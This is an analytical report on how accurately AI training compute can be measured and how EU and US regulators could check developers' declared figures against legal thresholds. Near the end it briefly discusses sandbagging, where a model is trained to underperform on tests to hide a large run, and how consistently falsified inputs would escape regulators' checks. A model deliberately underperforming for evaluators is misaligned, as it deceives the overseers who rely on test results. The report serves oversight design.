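Llama 3.1 405B trained on up to 16,384 chips, and the square root of 16,384 is 128. Even if the standard deviation between chips were 8%, the uncertainty would be 8% ÷ 128, or about 0.06%. With the more realistic 1.5%, it would be about 0.01%. For a model at the EU threshold, 0.01% is about 10^21 FLOP, which is far too little to matter for any declaration.

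Averaging over many chips doesn't reduce a systematic error. If a power limit makes every chip 5% slower than it was in the test, the average over 16,384 chips is also 5% slower. Hot weather, a change in cooling and a wrong figure for the maximum clock have the same kind of effect.

Real clusters have a mixture of both. On the mineral-oil cluster, Sinha and colleagues found two very slow chips in the same cabinet, and the operators flagged the pump that stirs the cabinet's oil for investigation. Chips that share a pump or a row of the building can be slow for the same reason. If such shared causes account for a fraction r of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), then

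Uncertainty of the average = spread × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ N)

If the spread between chips is 1.5% and a cause shared by the whole cluster accounts for a tenth of the variance, the uncertainty for 16,384 chips is about 0.5%. This is still small, but it is forty times the figure for independent chips, and adding more chips would hardly reduce it.

Meta's daily swing affected the whole cluster at once, so averaging over several full days would remove it, but averaging over chips wouldn't. A developer that took its utilisation from a test at night could overstate its compute by 1–2%, however many chips it tested. A longer test doesn't correct for permanently slow chips, so a developer that tests only one server for a week may get a very steady reading that doesn't represent the cluster.

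### The slowest chip sets the pace

Chips that train one model have to exchange results many times in each step, and an exchange can't finish until the last chip has contributed its part. The faster chips have to wait for the slower ones, so even a perfect average of the individual chips' speeds would not predict the speed of the run.

If the speeds of 16,384 chips follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5%, the slowest chip will be about 6% slower than the average. A developer that tested every chip separately would know the average almost exactly, but could still overestimate the run's speed by about 6%. Real outliers can make the gap larger. Golden and colleagues estimate that one H100 running at 1.2 GHz would lengthen a job's 95th-percentile step time by about 7% to 18%, depending on which part of the model it handles.

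This waiting makes training take longer without changing the number of operations the model needs. Devraj, Bowen and Singh (2026) checked this in *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* on four A100s training a language model together. For one type of matrix multiplication, the number of active clock cycles agreed across the chips to within one part in 100,000. The slower chips did the same work but lost time to idle cycles and brief drops in frequency.

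A slow chip affects the estimate in the same way as a slower clock. If one slow chip makes every step of the 56-day run 10% longer, the run takes 61.6 days and the measured utilisation falls from 45% to 41%, but the total compute is still 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer calculates the total with the 45% it had expected, it will declare 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Removing consistently slow chips reduces waiting but doesn't eliminate it. Devraj and colleagues studied about 300,000 exchanges on A100s, H100s and H200s, and found that the slowest chip changed from one exchange to the next. This is compatible with the finding that some chips are consistently slow, since a chip can be slower on average and still finish ahead of its neighbours at a given moment. In groups of eight, chips could spend nearly 40% of their communication time waiting for the slowest.

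Clock records alone can't replace a measured utilisation. When Sinha and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on four chips at a time, most of the chips ran at their maximum clock, yet performance varied by 22%. A developer could make its chips more predictable by holding them all at one fixed frequency. Devraj and colleagues tried this on four A100s, and it reduced but didn't eliminate the time chips spent waiting for each other. The lower frequencies that helped most also slowed training by up to 14%, which is hard to justify for a more precise estimate when the developer can count tokens while training at full speed.

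## How large is the total error, and when does it matter?

A developer with complete records can probably calculate its training compute to within 5% to 10%. An outsider who has to guess the running time and utilisation can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. These errors don't matter for a model at fifty times the threshold, but even the smaller one can determine the legal status of a model close to it. Both figures assume agreement on which computation to count, and different counting rules alone can double the total.

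### What the instruments record

A developer can draw on several kinds of records, each with its own weakness.

| Instrument | What it records | Known error |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Which chips a job occupied, and for how long | Very small for the time itself, but it includes stoppages (less than a tenth of the time in Meta's case) |
| Token counter in the training program | How many tokens the model has processed | Nearly exact, but it may leave out steps repeated after a crash |
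| FLOP profiler | The operations in the model's program | A factor of two if it counts a multiply-add as one operation, and often more errors in the backward pass |
| Activity counter on the chip | The share of clock ticks in which the tensor cores work | About a third too high for an H100 slowed by its power limit, unless the developer corrects for clock speed |
| Power sensor on the chip | Electrical power in watts | About 5%, with large gaps in sampling on some chips |

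The scheduler and the token counter can give different totals even when both work correctly. After a crash, the chips repeat the work done since the last saved state. The scheduler's hours include the lost work, but a count of the tokens behind the finished model does not. Llama 3.1's training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. If Meta had saved the model every 20 minutes, each interruption would have lost about 10 minutes of work on average, for a total of 6% of the period. The Commission's guidelines don't mention lost work, but they count compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which suggests that lost work should be left out.

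Power readings offer a separate indication of how hard the chips were working, though they aren't part of the formula for training compute. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested the built-in sensors of more than 70 Nvidia chips. They ran a program that alternated between heavy load and idling at controlled intervals, and checked readings against an external power meter. Nvidia specifies accuracy within 5 watts, but they found an error of 5%, which is 35 watts for a chip drawing 700 watts.

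They also found that the sensors on the A100 and H100 sample only a quarter of the running time, so the readings miss any change in power draw during the rest. Readings for the same short program on an A100 ranged from 80 to 200 watts. Better measurement practice reduced the error in measured energy use by an average of 35% in their test cases.

Over a training run of several months, the sampling gaps should matter less, because the sensor will sample every part of the training cycle many times. They would still matter if the sensor's readings happened to be synchronized with the training steps. Averaging across chips also would not remove a calibration error shared by all the sensors.

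Even a perfect power reading is a poor guide to the number of operations. An H100 that draws 700 watts at 41% utilisation needs about 4.8 gigawatt-hours to perform 10^25 FLOP. At the same power draw but 30% utilisation, that much electricity would yield only 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Combining the errors

In the hardware-based formula, C = N × L × H × U, small percentage errors add up. If the hours are 2% too high and the utilisation is 3% too high, the total is about 5% too high.

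Independent errors often partly cancel, so their typical combined size is smaller than their sum:

Error in C ≈ √(e_N² + e_L² + e_H² + e_U²)

where each e is the percentage error in one factor. This rule fails when errors share a cause. For example, immature software for a new chip can lower the utilisation and also cause crashes, which shorten the productive time. A developer that overlooked the problem would overestimate both factors, and the errors would add in full. A shared cause can also make errors cancel, as when slower clocks lengthen a run and lower its utilisation by the same proportion.

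Large errors are easier to express as factors than as percentages, since an estimate can be 200% too high but can't be 200% too low. An uncertainty of a factor of 1.4 means the true value may be anywhere from the estimate divided by 1.4 to the estimate multiplied by 1.4. If all the errors are in the same direction, the factors multiply. If the errors are independent, the square-root rule applies to the logarithms of the factors.

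Suppose a developer trains a model on 4,000 H100s. It has full logs and measured its utilisation during the run. An outsider has read that the cluster has about 4,000 chips, thinks the run lasted between 60 and 120 days, and doesn't know whether the developer used a 16-bit or an 8-bit format. For utilisation, the outsider uses 30% to 50%, the typical range for large runs in Epoch AI's documentation. The developer's percentages in the table and the outsider's uncertainty about the number of chips are assumptions.

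| Factor | Developer with full logs | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1% | Factor of 1.2 |
| Running time | 2% | Factor of 1.4 |
| Peak performance | None, if utilisation uses the same peak | Factor of 1.4 |
| Utilisation | 4% | Factor of 1.3 |
| **Total, independent errors** | **4.6%** | **Factor of 1.8** |
| **Total, all errors in one direction** | **7%** | **Factor of 3.1** |

The outsider's central estimate is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The range is 8.9 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^25 if the errors are independent, and 5.1 × 10^24 to 4.9 × 10^25 in the worst case. The outsider can therefore conclude that the model is below the American threshold of 10^26, but can't tell whether it passes the EU threshold of 10^25. Learning the number format would help as much as learning the exact length of the run.

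The developer's estimate may become less accurate when it includes the later stages of training, because the records for those stages may be less complete. If those stages make up 15% of the total and the developer knows their compute to within 30%, they add an error of 4.5% of the total (0.15 × 30%). The combined error rises to about 6%, which is still small because the later stages are a small part of the total.

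A forecast made before training is less certain. If the running time and the utilisation could each turn out 20% higher than planned, the typical combined error is 28%. If the same cause raises both by 20%, the true total will be 44% above the forecast.

### The Commission's 30% margin

The European Commission lets a provider estimate training compute by any method, as long as the result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The provider should document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission says it allows this margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, especially before training is complete.

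A developer with full logs should have no trouble meeting this standard. The forecast above would meet it only if its errors were independent.

The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so a provider that reports R is claiming that the true total lies between 0.7 × R and 1.3 × R. The true total could be above the EU threshold if 1.3 × R is more than 10^25, and below it if 0.7 × R is less than 10^25:

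10^25 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 7.7 × 10^24

10^25 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 × 10^25

A model whose figure falls between these two could be above or below the threshold. This range extends further above the threshold than below it because 30% of a larger figure is a larger amount.

The same calculation for the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models gives a zone from 7.7 × 10^22 to 1.43 × 10^23. Two of the eight models the Commission used to justify that threshold fall inside this zone: the image generator at 1.08 × 10^23 and the language model with 600 million parameters at 1.3 × 10^23.

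The Commission doesn't specify how certain a provider has to be that its error is below 30%. If errors are normally distributed around the reported figure, an engineer might treat 30% as two standard deviations, an outer limit that only about one estimate in twenty exceeds, or as one standard deviation, a typical error that about a third of estimates exceed. The choice changes the probability that a model with reported compute near the threshold is actually above it.

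| Reported figure (FLOP) | Chance that the true total exceeds 10^25, if 30% is an outer limit | The same chance, if 30% is the typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 × 10^24 | 2% | 16% |
| 8.5 × 10^24 | 12% | 28% |
| 9.5 × 10^24 | 36% | 43% |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 73% | 62% |
| 1.43 × 10^25 | 98% | 84% |

### What must a provider in the zone of doubt do?

Under the guidelines, providers compare the estimate itself with 10^25, and there is no explicit rule for an estimate whose error margin includes that threshold. A provider that estimates 1.1 × 10^25 should notify the Commission, while one that estimates 9.5 × 10^24 need only keep monitoring its compute. On this reading, the margin doesn't affect the duty to notify.

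But in the same paragraph, the Commission also says that a provider may have to notify before training is complete if it can reasonably foresee that the threshold is "reasonably likely to be met". A provider with an estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 and a 30% margin has roughly a 40% chance of being above the threshold. The provider would find it hard to argue that this isn't reasonably likely, particularly since its own documentation of its uncertainties should show that chance.

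An honest estimate within the margin may not protect the provider. The AI Act bases its presumption on the compute actually used, and non-binding guidelines can't change that. If the true total was 1.1 × 10^25, the model met the condition even though its provider reported 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith. The Commission might take this into account when deciding on a fine, but the guidelines don't commit it to doing so.

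A cautious provider would therefore contact the AI Office before the question becomes a dispute. The guidelines encourage informal cooperation during training. The provider could also reduce its uncertainty first, which may take little effort if the uncertainty comes from assuming a utilisation rate that it could measure.

### How often does a figure fall on the wrong side?

A regulator, by contrast, wants to know how many models above the threshold will escape notice. Suppose a model's true training compute is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and honest estimates of it have a standard deviation of 20%, or 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The 10^25 FLOP threshold is then 10^24 FLOP, or 0.45 standard deviations, below the true value. If the estimates are normally distributed, about 32% of them would wrongly place the model under the threshold.

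| True total (FLOP) | Reported below 10^25 with a 5% spread | With a 20% spread | With a 30% spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 × 10^25 | 17% | 41% | 44% |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 3% | 32% | 38% |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | Almost never | 5% | 13% |
| 2.0 × 10^25 | Almost never | 0.6% | 5% |

In the second row, better records that narrow the spread to 5% reduce the failures from one in three to about one in thirty. At twice the threshold, even a rough estimate is nearly always good enough.

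A model below the threshold can also be reported as above it. With a 20% spread, the chance of this is 29% for a model with a true total of 9 × 10^24.

Letting developers choose their estimation method makes low figures more likely. Suppose the developer of the 1.1 × 10^25 model makes one estimate from its chips and another from the model's design, each with an independent 20% spread, and reports the lower one. The chance that the reported figure falls below the threshold rises from 32% with one estimate to 54%. The developer would not have to falsify anything, and both estimates might meet the 30% standard. Fixing the method in advance would remove this advantage but would not make either method more accurate.

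### Modified models

Errors have a larger effect on the one-third rule for modified models, because it divides one estimate by another. If each can be wrong by 30%, the true ratio can differ from the reported one by a factor between

0.7 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.54 and 1.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.86

Suppose the original provider reported 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a second company reports 5 × 10^24 FLOP for its modification. The reported ratio is 25%, which is below the limit, but the true ratio could be as low as 13% (3.5 × 10^24 ÷ 2.6 × 10^25) or as high as 46% (6.5 × 10^24 ÷ 1.4 × 10^25). For any reported ratio from 18% to 62%, the true ratio could be above or below the limit.

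These are the extreme cases. If the two errors are independent, the combined error is typically about 1.4 times as large as either alone. If both companies make the same mistake, such as ignoring the extra computation for long texts, the mistakes may cancel in the ratio. A shared method therefore helps more with a ratio than with a fixed threshold, where a shared mistake remains in full.

If the second company can't estimate the original total, the Commission's fixed substitute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for systemic-risk models removes one of the two errors and narrows the zone of doubt to between about 2.6 × 10^24 and 4.8 × 10^24. However, the substitute may be far from a third of the real total. For an original model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a third would be 1.7 × 10^25, five times the substitute. Outside estimates of undisclosed models can be very rough, and the Commission doesn't say how rough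 an estimate can be before it no longer counts as one.

### Estimates of undisclosed models

Many leading developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders rely on estimates. Epoch AI lists 33 models, announced up to mid-2025, that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It believes another 22 are below that threshold but can't confidently rule them out.

When a developer has published too little about a model to calculate its training compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute that corresponds to the score of the model in question on each curve and uses the median.

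To check this method, Epoch AI held out models with known totals and estimated those totals from the remaining data. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the EU threshold.

The method is also becoming harder to use. Epoch AI doesn't apply it to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they compute for longer when they answer a question and their scores may therefore relate differently to training compute. It also didn't use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because algorithms had improved since the models in the comparison and the estimate would probably have been too high. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate.

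Epoch AI's documentation sorts the estimates in its database into three confidence levels. With 90% confidence, the true value should be within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, 10 of a "likely" one and 31 of a "speculative" one. The list of 33 models uses other labels, which don't match these levels exactly. For example, GPT-4's estimate is "speculative" in the documentation but is labelled "low-precision" in the list. A more useful test is how large an error would have to be to move a model from one side of a legal threshold to the other.

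| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | 50 times higher | 5 times higher |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 times higher | 4.6 times higher |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 15 times higher | 1.5 times higher |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 6.4 times higher | 1.6 times lower |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 3.4 times higher | 2.9 times lower |
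| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 times higher | 4.8 times lower |
| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 times higher | 9 times lower |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10^25 | At the threshold | 10 times lower |

The two Grok models would remain well above the EU threshold even if the estimates were ten times too high, and above the American threshold of 10^26 even if they were three times too high. Claude Opus 4 is almost as clearly above the EU threshold, but Epoch AI thinks its total was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so it could be on either side of the American one.

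Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from comments by its developer, Anthropic, that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". The estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26, almost exactly the span between the two legal thresholds. The model is therefore probably above the lower threshold and below the upper one, but the range leaves almost no margin at either end.

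A compute estimate can depend heavily on an analyst's judgement, as it did for Inflection-2.5. The developer said training took 40% of the compute used for GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount used to train the model's predecessor, because the newer model performed better. The reasoning is plausible, but a better model doesn't necessarily take more compute.

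Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, 12 have estimates at least three times the EU threshold, so an error within the range of Epoch AI's best category wouldn't bring them below it. Another six are under 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would be uncertain whether they exceed the threshold even if their estimates were as accurate as the Commission requires from a developer with access to its own records.

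The most advanced models have since moved further above the EU threshold, if past growth has continued. Epoch AI's overview of its findings reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and still lists Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known run. On that trend, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would take about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Even if that estimate were 31 times too high, the model would have used 8 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times the EU threshold. But an error that large would leave it unclear whether the model exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

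### How many models will cross the thresholds?

The largest training runs are moving well above 10^25 FLOP, so borderline cases will increasingly come from developers some way behind the leaders. Their number depends on how many models reach that size.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of models above the 10^26 threshold. It first estimates the compute of each year's largest training run from spending on chips, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that other models are distributed below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010, with an adjustment for how many developers stay close to the frontier. Finally, it draws the expected number of new models from that distribution and counts those above the threshold.

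| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

The scenarios differ by a factor of eight or nine, far more than any plausible error in measuring a single run's compute. But all of them show steep growth, starting from one model when xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025.

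A regulator may have to deal with more models than projected by Epoch AI, which counts only notable ones, such as those that are widely used, highly cited or the best of their kind. When it made the projections, it knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, but considered only 156 of them notable. It also counts a base model and all the versions made from it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a single entry. The undercount should be smallest for thresholds near the frontier and grow as the frontier moves past them, as is happening with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

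Six of the 25 numerical estimates in the 2025 list, about a quarter, were above the EU threshold but within the zone of doubt. If the same share applied to the median projection for 10^26, about seven models would be borderline by the start of 2027 and more than fifty by 2030. Models just below the threshold would add to both numbers. These are rough guesses, because the share comes from a small sample and could easily change as the largest runs grow, but the number of borderline cases will probably rise even if measurement improves.

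A higher threshold would cover fewer models, but errors in measuring compute would still leave doubt about whether some models near it were covered. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would require raising the threshold repeatedly as compute grows. The threshold would then stay close to the amount of compute used in the largest developers' training runs. Those developers should have the best records of their training compute, but they also make many of the models for which outsiders have only speculative estimates.

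## How can a regulator check a figure that a developer declares?

A regulator can compare a declared compute figure with other information about the same training run, such as the developer's chip-hours, electricity use and cloud bills. This can expose large errors and careless lies, but it can't reliably expose a modest understatement, because honest estimates of the same run often differ by as much. If the developer never declared the run, there is no figure to check, and the regulator first has to find out that the run took place.

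### Comparing several estimates of one run

In a concordance check, the regulator checks whether two or more estimates of a training run's compute, made in different ways, agree. Erben and colleagues would start with the two estimates they want every developer to report, one based on chips and hours and the other on the model's design. They call a gap of more than tenfold implausible and treat it as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could then ask for the inputs behind each estimate and redo the calculations.

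Electricity can provide a third estimate. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the model's "known or estimated energy consumption", from which the regulator can work out the chip-hours:

Chip-hours = energy used ÷ power per chip

Suppose a developer reports 9 gigawatt-hours for a run on H100s. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the run used 6.4 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, the total comes to 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. But if the building is efficient and each chip accounts for only 1.2 kilowatts, the same electricity gives 1.07 × 10^25, which is above it.

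The electricity figure is an independent check only if it comes from a meter. The Act seems to let a developer estimate its energy use instead, by multiplying its chip-hours by the power of a chip. Dividing that estimate by the same power would return the chip-hours the developer had already reported.

### How small an understatement can the check catch?

Honest estimates of the same training run commonly differ by a factor of 1.4, and sometimes by a factor of two or more, so a regulator can't investigate every gap between a declared figure and another estimate. The gap it tolerates determines how much compute a developer can hide.

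Suppose the regulator compares the geometric mean of the two estimates with the threshold, as Erben and colleagues suggest in their main text. The true total is T. The developer reports its chips and hours truthfully but makes the estimate from the model's design too low by a factor of g, for instance by leaving out some of the training tokens. The mean is then

√(T × T ÷ g) = T ÷ √g

If the regulator investigates only gaps of more than tenfold, the developer can use this method to get under the EU threshold with a true total of up to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the regulator investigates every gap above twofold, that limit drops to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the regulator will also question many developers who did nothing wrong.

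A large gap is a good reason to ask questions, but calling it evidence of non-compliance seems too strong. Even a tenfold gap can have an innocent explanation. The Commission's Model H has a gap that large, and nothing suggests that its developer misreported anything.

The regulator learns more from the inputs than from the two totals. It can calculate the utilisation that the developer's figures imply by dividing the operations the design requires by the most that the reported chips could have done in the reported hours. If the true utilisation was 41% and the developer reported only half of its tokens, the implied utilisation would be about 20%. That is barely within the usual range for language models, and it would look odd if other developers were reaching 40% on the same chips. Erben and colleagues expect such comparisons between companies to make the check more reliable, but not completely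 so.

These checks can't catch a developer that falsifies all its inputs consistently. If a run took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer reduces its reported hours, tokens and electricity by a quarter each, all three estimates also fall by a quarter, to about 9 × 10^24, and agree as well as they did before. Erben and colleagues concede that the check can't detect fraudulent reporting, because all the information comes from the developer. A more direct check would require the regulator, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

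The Commission's 30% margin also makes a declared figure harder to challenge. A developer that reports 9.3 × 10^24 for that same run is within the margin, since 1.3 × 9.3 × 10^24 is slightly more than 1.2 × 10^25. Even if a regulator learned the true total, it would have to show that the developer didn't believe its own estimate before it could call the estimate improper.

### What a cloud company can confirm

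Many developers rent their chips, and the company that rents them out keeps its own records. According to Ansari, these records cover the type and number of chips, the chip-hours, the layout of the network between chips, the power drawn and the network capacity used. Cloud companies already collect this information for billing, improving their service and detecting fraud, so he rates this way of checking as deployable now.

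These records can indicate what kind of work a customer was doing. Using tens of thousands of chips on a fast internal network for weeks suggests a large training run. Software can also distinguish training from other work by patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

That accuracy was measured on customers who weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on disguised work. The classifiers would also raise many false alarms where large training runs are rare. If 10 of a cloud company's 1,000 large jobs were training runs, and a classifier misjudged 5% of the training runs and 5% of the other jobs, it would correctly flag nine or ten jobs and wrongly flag about 50.

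The regulator can estimate the compute by multiplying the rented chip-hours by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilisation, or it can have the cloud company estimate it from activity within the cluster. Erben and colleagues consider the second approach more precise, but say that both give only an upper bound on the size of a training run, because the customer may have used some of the hours for other work or left them unused.

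For example, a developer that rents 4,096 H100s for 100 days could perform about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If it declares 9 × 10^24, the regulator can't disprove that from the cloud records, because the developer can say that a third of the hours went to something else. The true figure could also be above 1.4 × 10^25. At 50% utilisation, the chips would have performed 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and if the developer trained in an 8-bit format, the figure could be higher still.

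Cloud records are more reliable for showing that a developer stayed below a compute threshold than for showing that it crossed one. For example, if the regulator knows that a developer used no chips other than rented H100s, a total of fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours rules out 10^25 FLOP, even for training in a dense 8-bit format.

A regulator often can't get records that are both independent and complete. Some developers train in their own data centres, and some belong to the same company as their cloud supplier, so the records come from an interested party. Others can divide the work among several suppliers. Pre-training is hard to divide because the chips exchange results many times in each step, but a developer can easily generate its training text somewhere else. In the invented project that totalled 11.4 × 10^24 operations under the Commission's rules, generating the text took 2.0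 × 10^24. If a second supplier did that part, the first supplier's records would cover only 9.4 × 10^24 of the countable operations.

The location of data centres is another obstacle for the EU. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that around 75% of them are outside Europe, so a compulsory scheme would depend on enforcing EU law abroad or on the cooperation of other governments. They suggest a voluntary version in which a developer asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as proof. That would suit an honest developer slightly below the threshold, but a dishonest one wouldn't ask for the records. Honest developers might also refuse, to protect confidential information, so the regulator couldn't conclude much from a refusal.

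### Finding a run that nobody declared

A regulator looking for an undeclared training run has to start with the companies that could have carried it out, the models on the market, or people who know about it.

| Method | Accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification by cloud companies | Gives an upper bound on each customer's compute; no established detection rate | Misses developers with their own chips and work split among suppliers |
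| Register of large clusters | Shows who could train a large model, not who did | Misses clusters below the reporting limit |
| Inference from benchmark results | Wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average | Works only once a model exists, and overestimates efficiently trained ones |
| Whistleblowers | Potentially exact | Someone with the right knowledge has to come forward |

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies in the United States establish who their customers are, as banks must. A cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and convert them into operations. Before a customer reached a set total, the company would verify the customer's identity, owners and stated purpose. It would keep records and report customers that matched a high-risk profile. A European regulator with access to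 such records could look for companies that had rented enough compute to train a large model and released one in the EU without notifying the Commission.

Executive Order 14110 contained a narrower version of this, requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who were training highly capable models and report them to the Secretary of Commerce. Ansari takes the order as a sign that such reporting is workable, but notes that nobody tested how accurate or complete it would be if customers tried to avoid being reported.

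Banking gives some idea of how developers might respond to a reporting threshold. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money across several accounts or days to avoid being reported. Congress later made this a crime. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

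Egan and Heim point out that antitrust law may prevent competing cloud companies from comparing their customer lists, which is the obvious way to catch a customer who splits its work among them. A customer's stated purpose is also hard to verify, because some cloud services are designed so that the company can't look at the data. Egan and Heim suggest judging the purpose from the type of cluster, its network and the chip-hours, but this evidence has the same uncertainties as other cloud records.

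### Registers of large clusters

A register of large clusters would also cover developers that own their chips. A regulator could start the register from public statements, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, and then add what cluster owners and chip sellers are required to disclose. Erben and colleagues think this is manageable because few companies have enough chips for a training run above the threshold.

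The American order's reporting rule for clusters above 10^20 operations per second was a register of this kind. Erben and colleagues say it required companies to report where these clusters were, while Ansari says it applied to cloud companies that host them. Only the first version would cover a developer's private data centre.

The order's limit would be far too high for enforcing the EU threshold. The limit of 10^20 operations per second equals the combined peak of about 101,000 H100s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, or about 25,000 using the highest peak on Nvidia's datasheet. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s, which would not have been on the register by either measure, although the training used about four times the compute set by the EU threshold.

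A developer needs only about 2,900 H100s, with a combined peak of 2.9 × 10^18 operations per second, to reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. A European register would therefore need a limit around 35 times lower than the American one. The register would include many more clusters, many of them owned by organisations that would never train a large model.

Some owners might not register their clusters. Regulators could look for these in satellite images, in electricity data or, as Ansari notes, by their heat. But an AI cluster consumes power much like a supercomputer simulating the climate, and Ansari found no published study of how often power data would lead to a false detection. Erben and colleagues would reserve such surveillance for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud, because it is intrusive. Even after locating the chips, the regulator would still have to find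 out what they had computed.

### Working backwards from test results

A regulator can estimate training compute from benchmark scores without confidential information, as Epoch AI does for models whose developers don't disclose their compute. The method also works for undeclared models, provided the regulator can test them. Erben and colleagues suggest using it for spot checks on models whose developers report totals clearly below the threshold.

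A regulator that estimates training compute from benchmark scores can detect only large discrepancies, because these estimates can be off by a factor of five. If a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the estimate is 1.5 × 10^25, the regulator learns almost nothing, since Epoch AI's estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was wrong by about as much. A tenfold gap, such as a declared 2 × 10^24 FLOP against an estimate of 2 × 10^25, is too large to be an ordinary error.

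The developer might still be telling the truth, because learning from a stronger model can save enough compute to produce this gap, so the regulator would have to ask how the developer trained the model.

Developers could also make their models do badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Erben and colleagues discuss this as an objection to legal thresholds based on benchmark scores, but it applies equally here. A developer that wanted to hide a large run could train the model to underperform on the best-known tests, or give the regulator a weaker version than the one it sells.

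### Whistleblowers

An employee who booked the chips or wrote the report may know that the declared figure is false. So of these sources, only whistleblowers are likely to expose a consistent set of false inputs from a developer that runs its own data centre. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

The AI Office now has a tool for reporting violations of the AI Act. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), it is for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. Follow-up questions matter for compute because a tip that the declared figure is too low is of little use until the regulator learns which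 run or which hours were left out.

Erben and colleagues want the same protection for employees of cloud companies, who could confirm the chip-hours independently of the developer. A cloud technician may not count as professionally connected to the developer under the AI Office's description, although a supplier's staff plausibly would.

No one knows how often an insider would come forward. Large developers employ many people who could notice a hidden training run lasting several months, so concealing one would be risky. Far fewer would notice if a colleague had entered a utilisation of 36% instead of 44%, and those who did might mistake it for an honest estimate.

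### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act already entitles the Commission to most of the information it would need for a concordance check. Every provider of a general-purpose model must normally keep technical documentation that includes the model's design, training compute, training time and energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office on request. This duty also covers models below 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission can examine a developer that never notified it.

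Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that some documentation duties may not apply to open-source models unless they are in the systemic-risk class. A developer that understates its open-source model's training compute to stay out of that class can therefore claim to be exempt from keeping the documents that would show the understatement.

The Commission can use Article 91 of the AI Act to request any additional information it needs to assess whether a provider complies. That could include scheduler logs, electricity bills and cloud invoices. But the article covers only the provider of the model, so the Commission can't use it to demand records directly from an independent cloud company.

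If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts. In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* specified what the Commission may request access to, including the source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Access may extend to everything the provider's employees can use.

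If the Commission had the parameters, it could count them instead of relying on the developer's number. It could not count the training tokens this way, because the finished parameters contain no record of how many there were. The regulation doesn't mention training clusters or their logs. Its list is open-ended, so the Commission could try to include them, but a provider might object that access to a model doesn't cover them.

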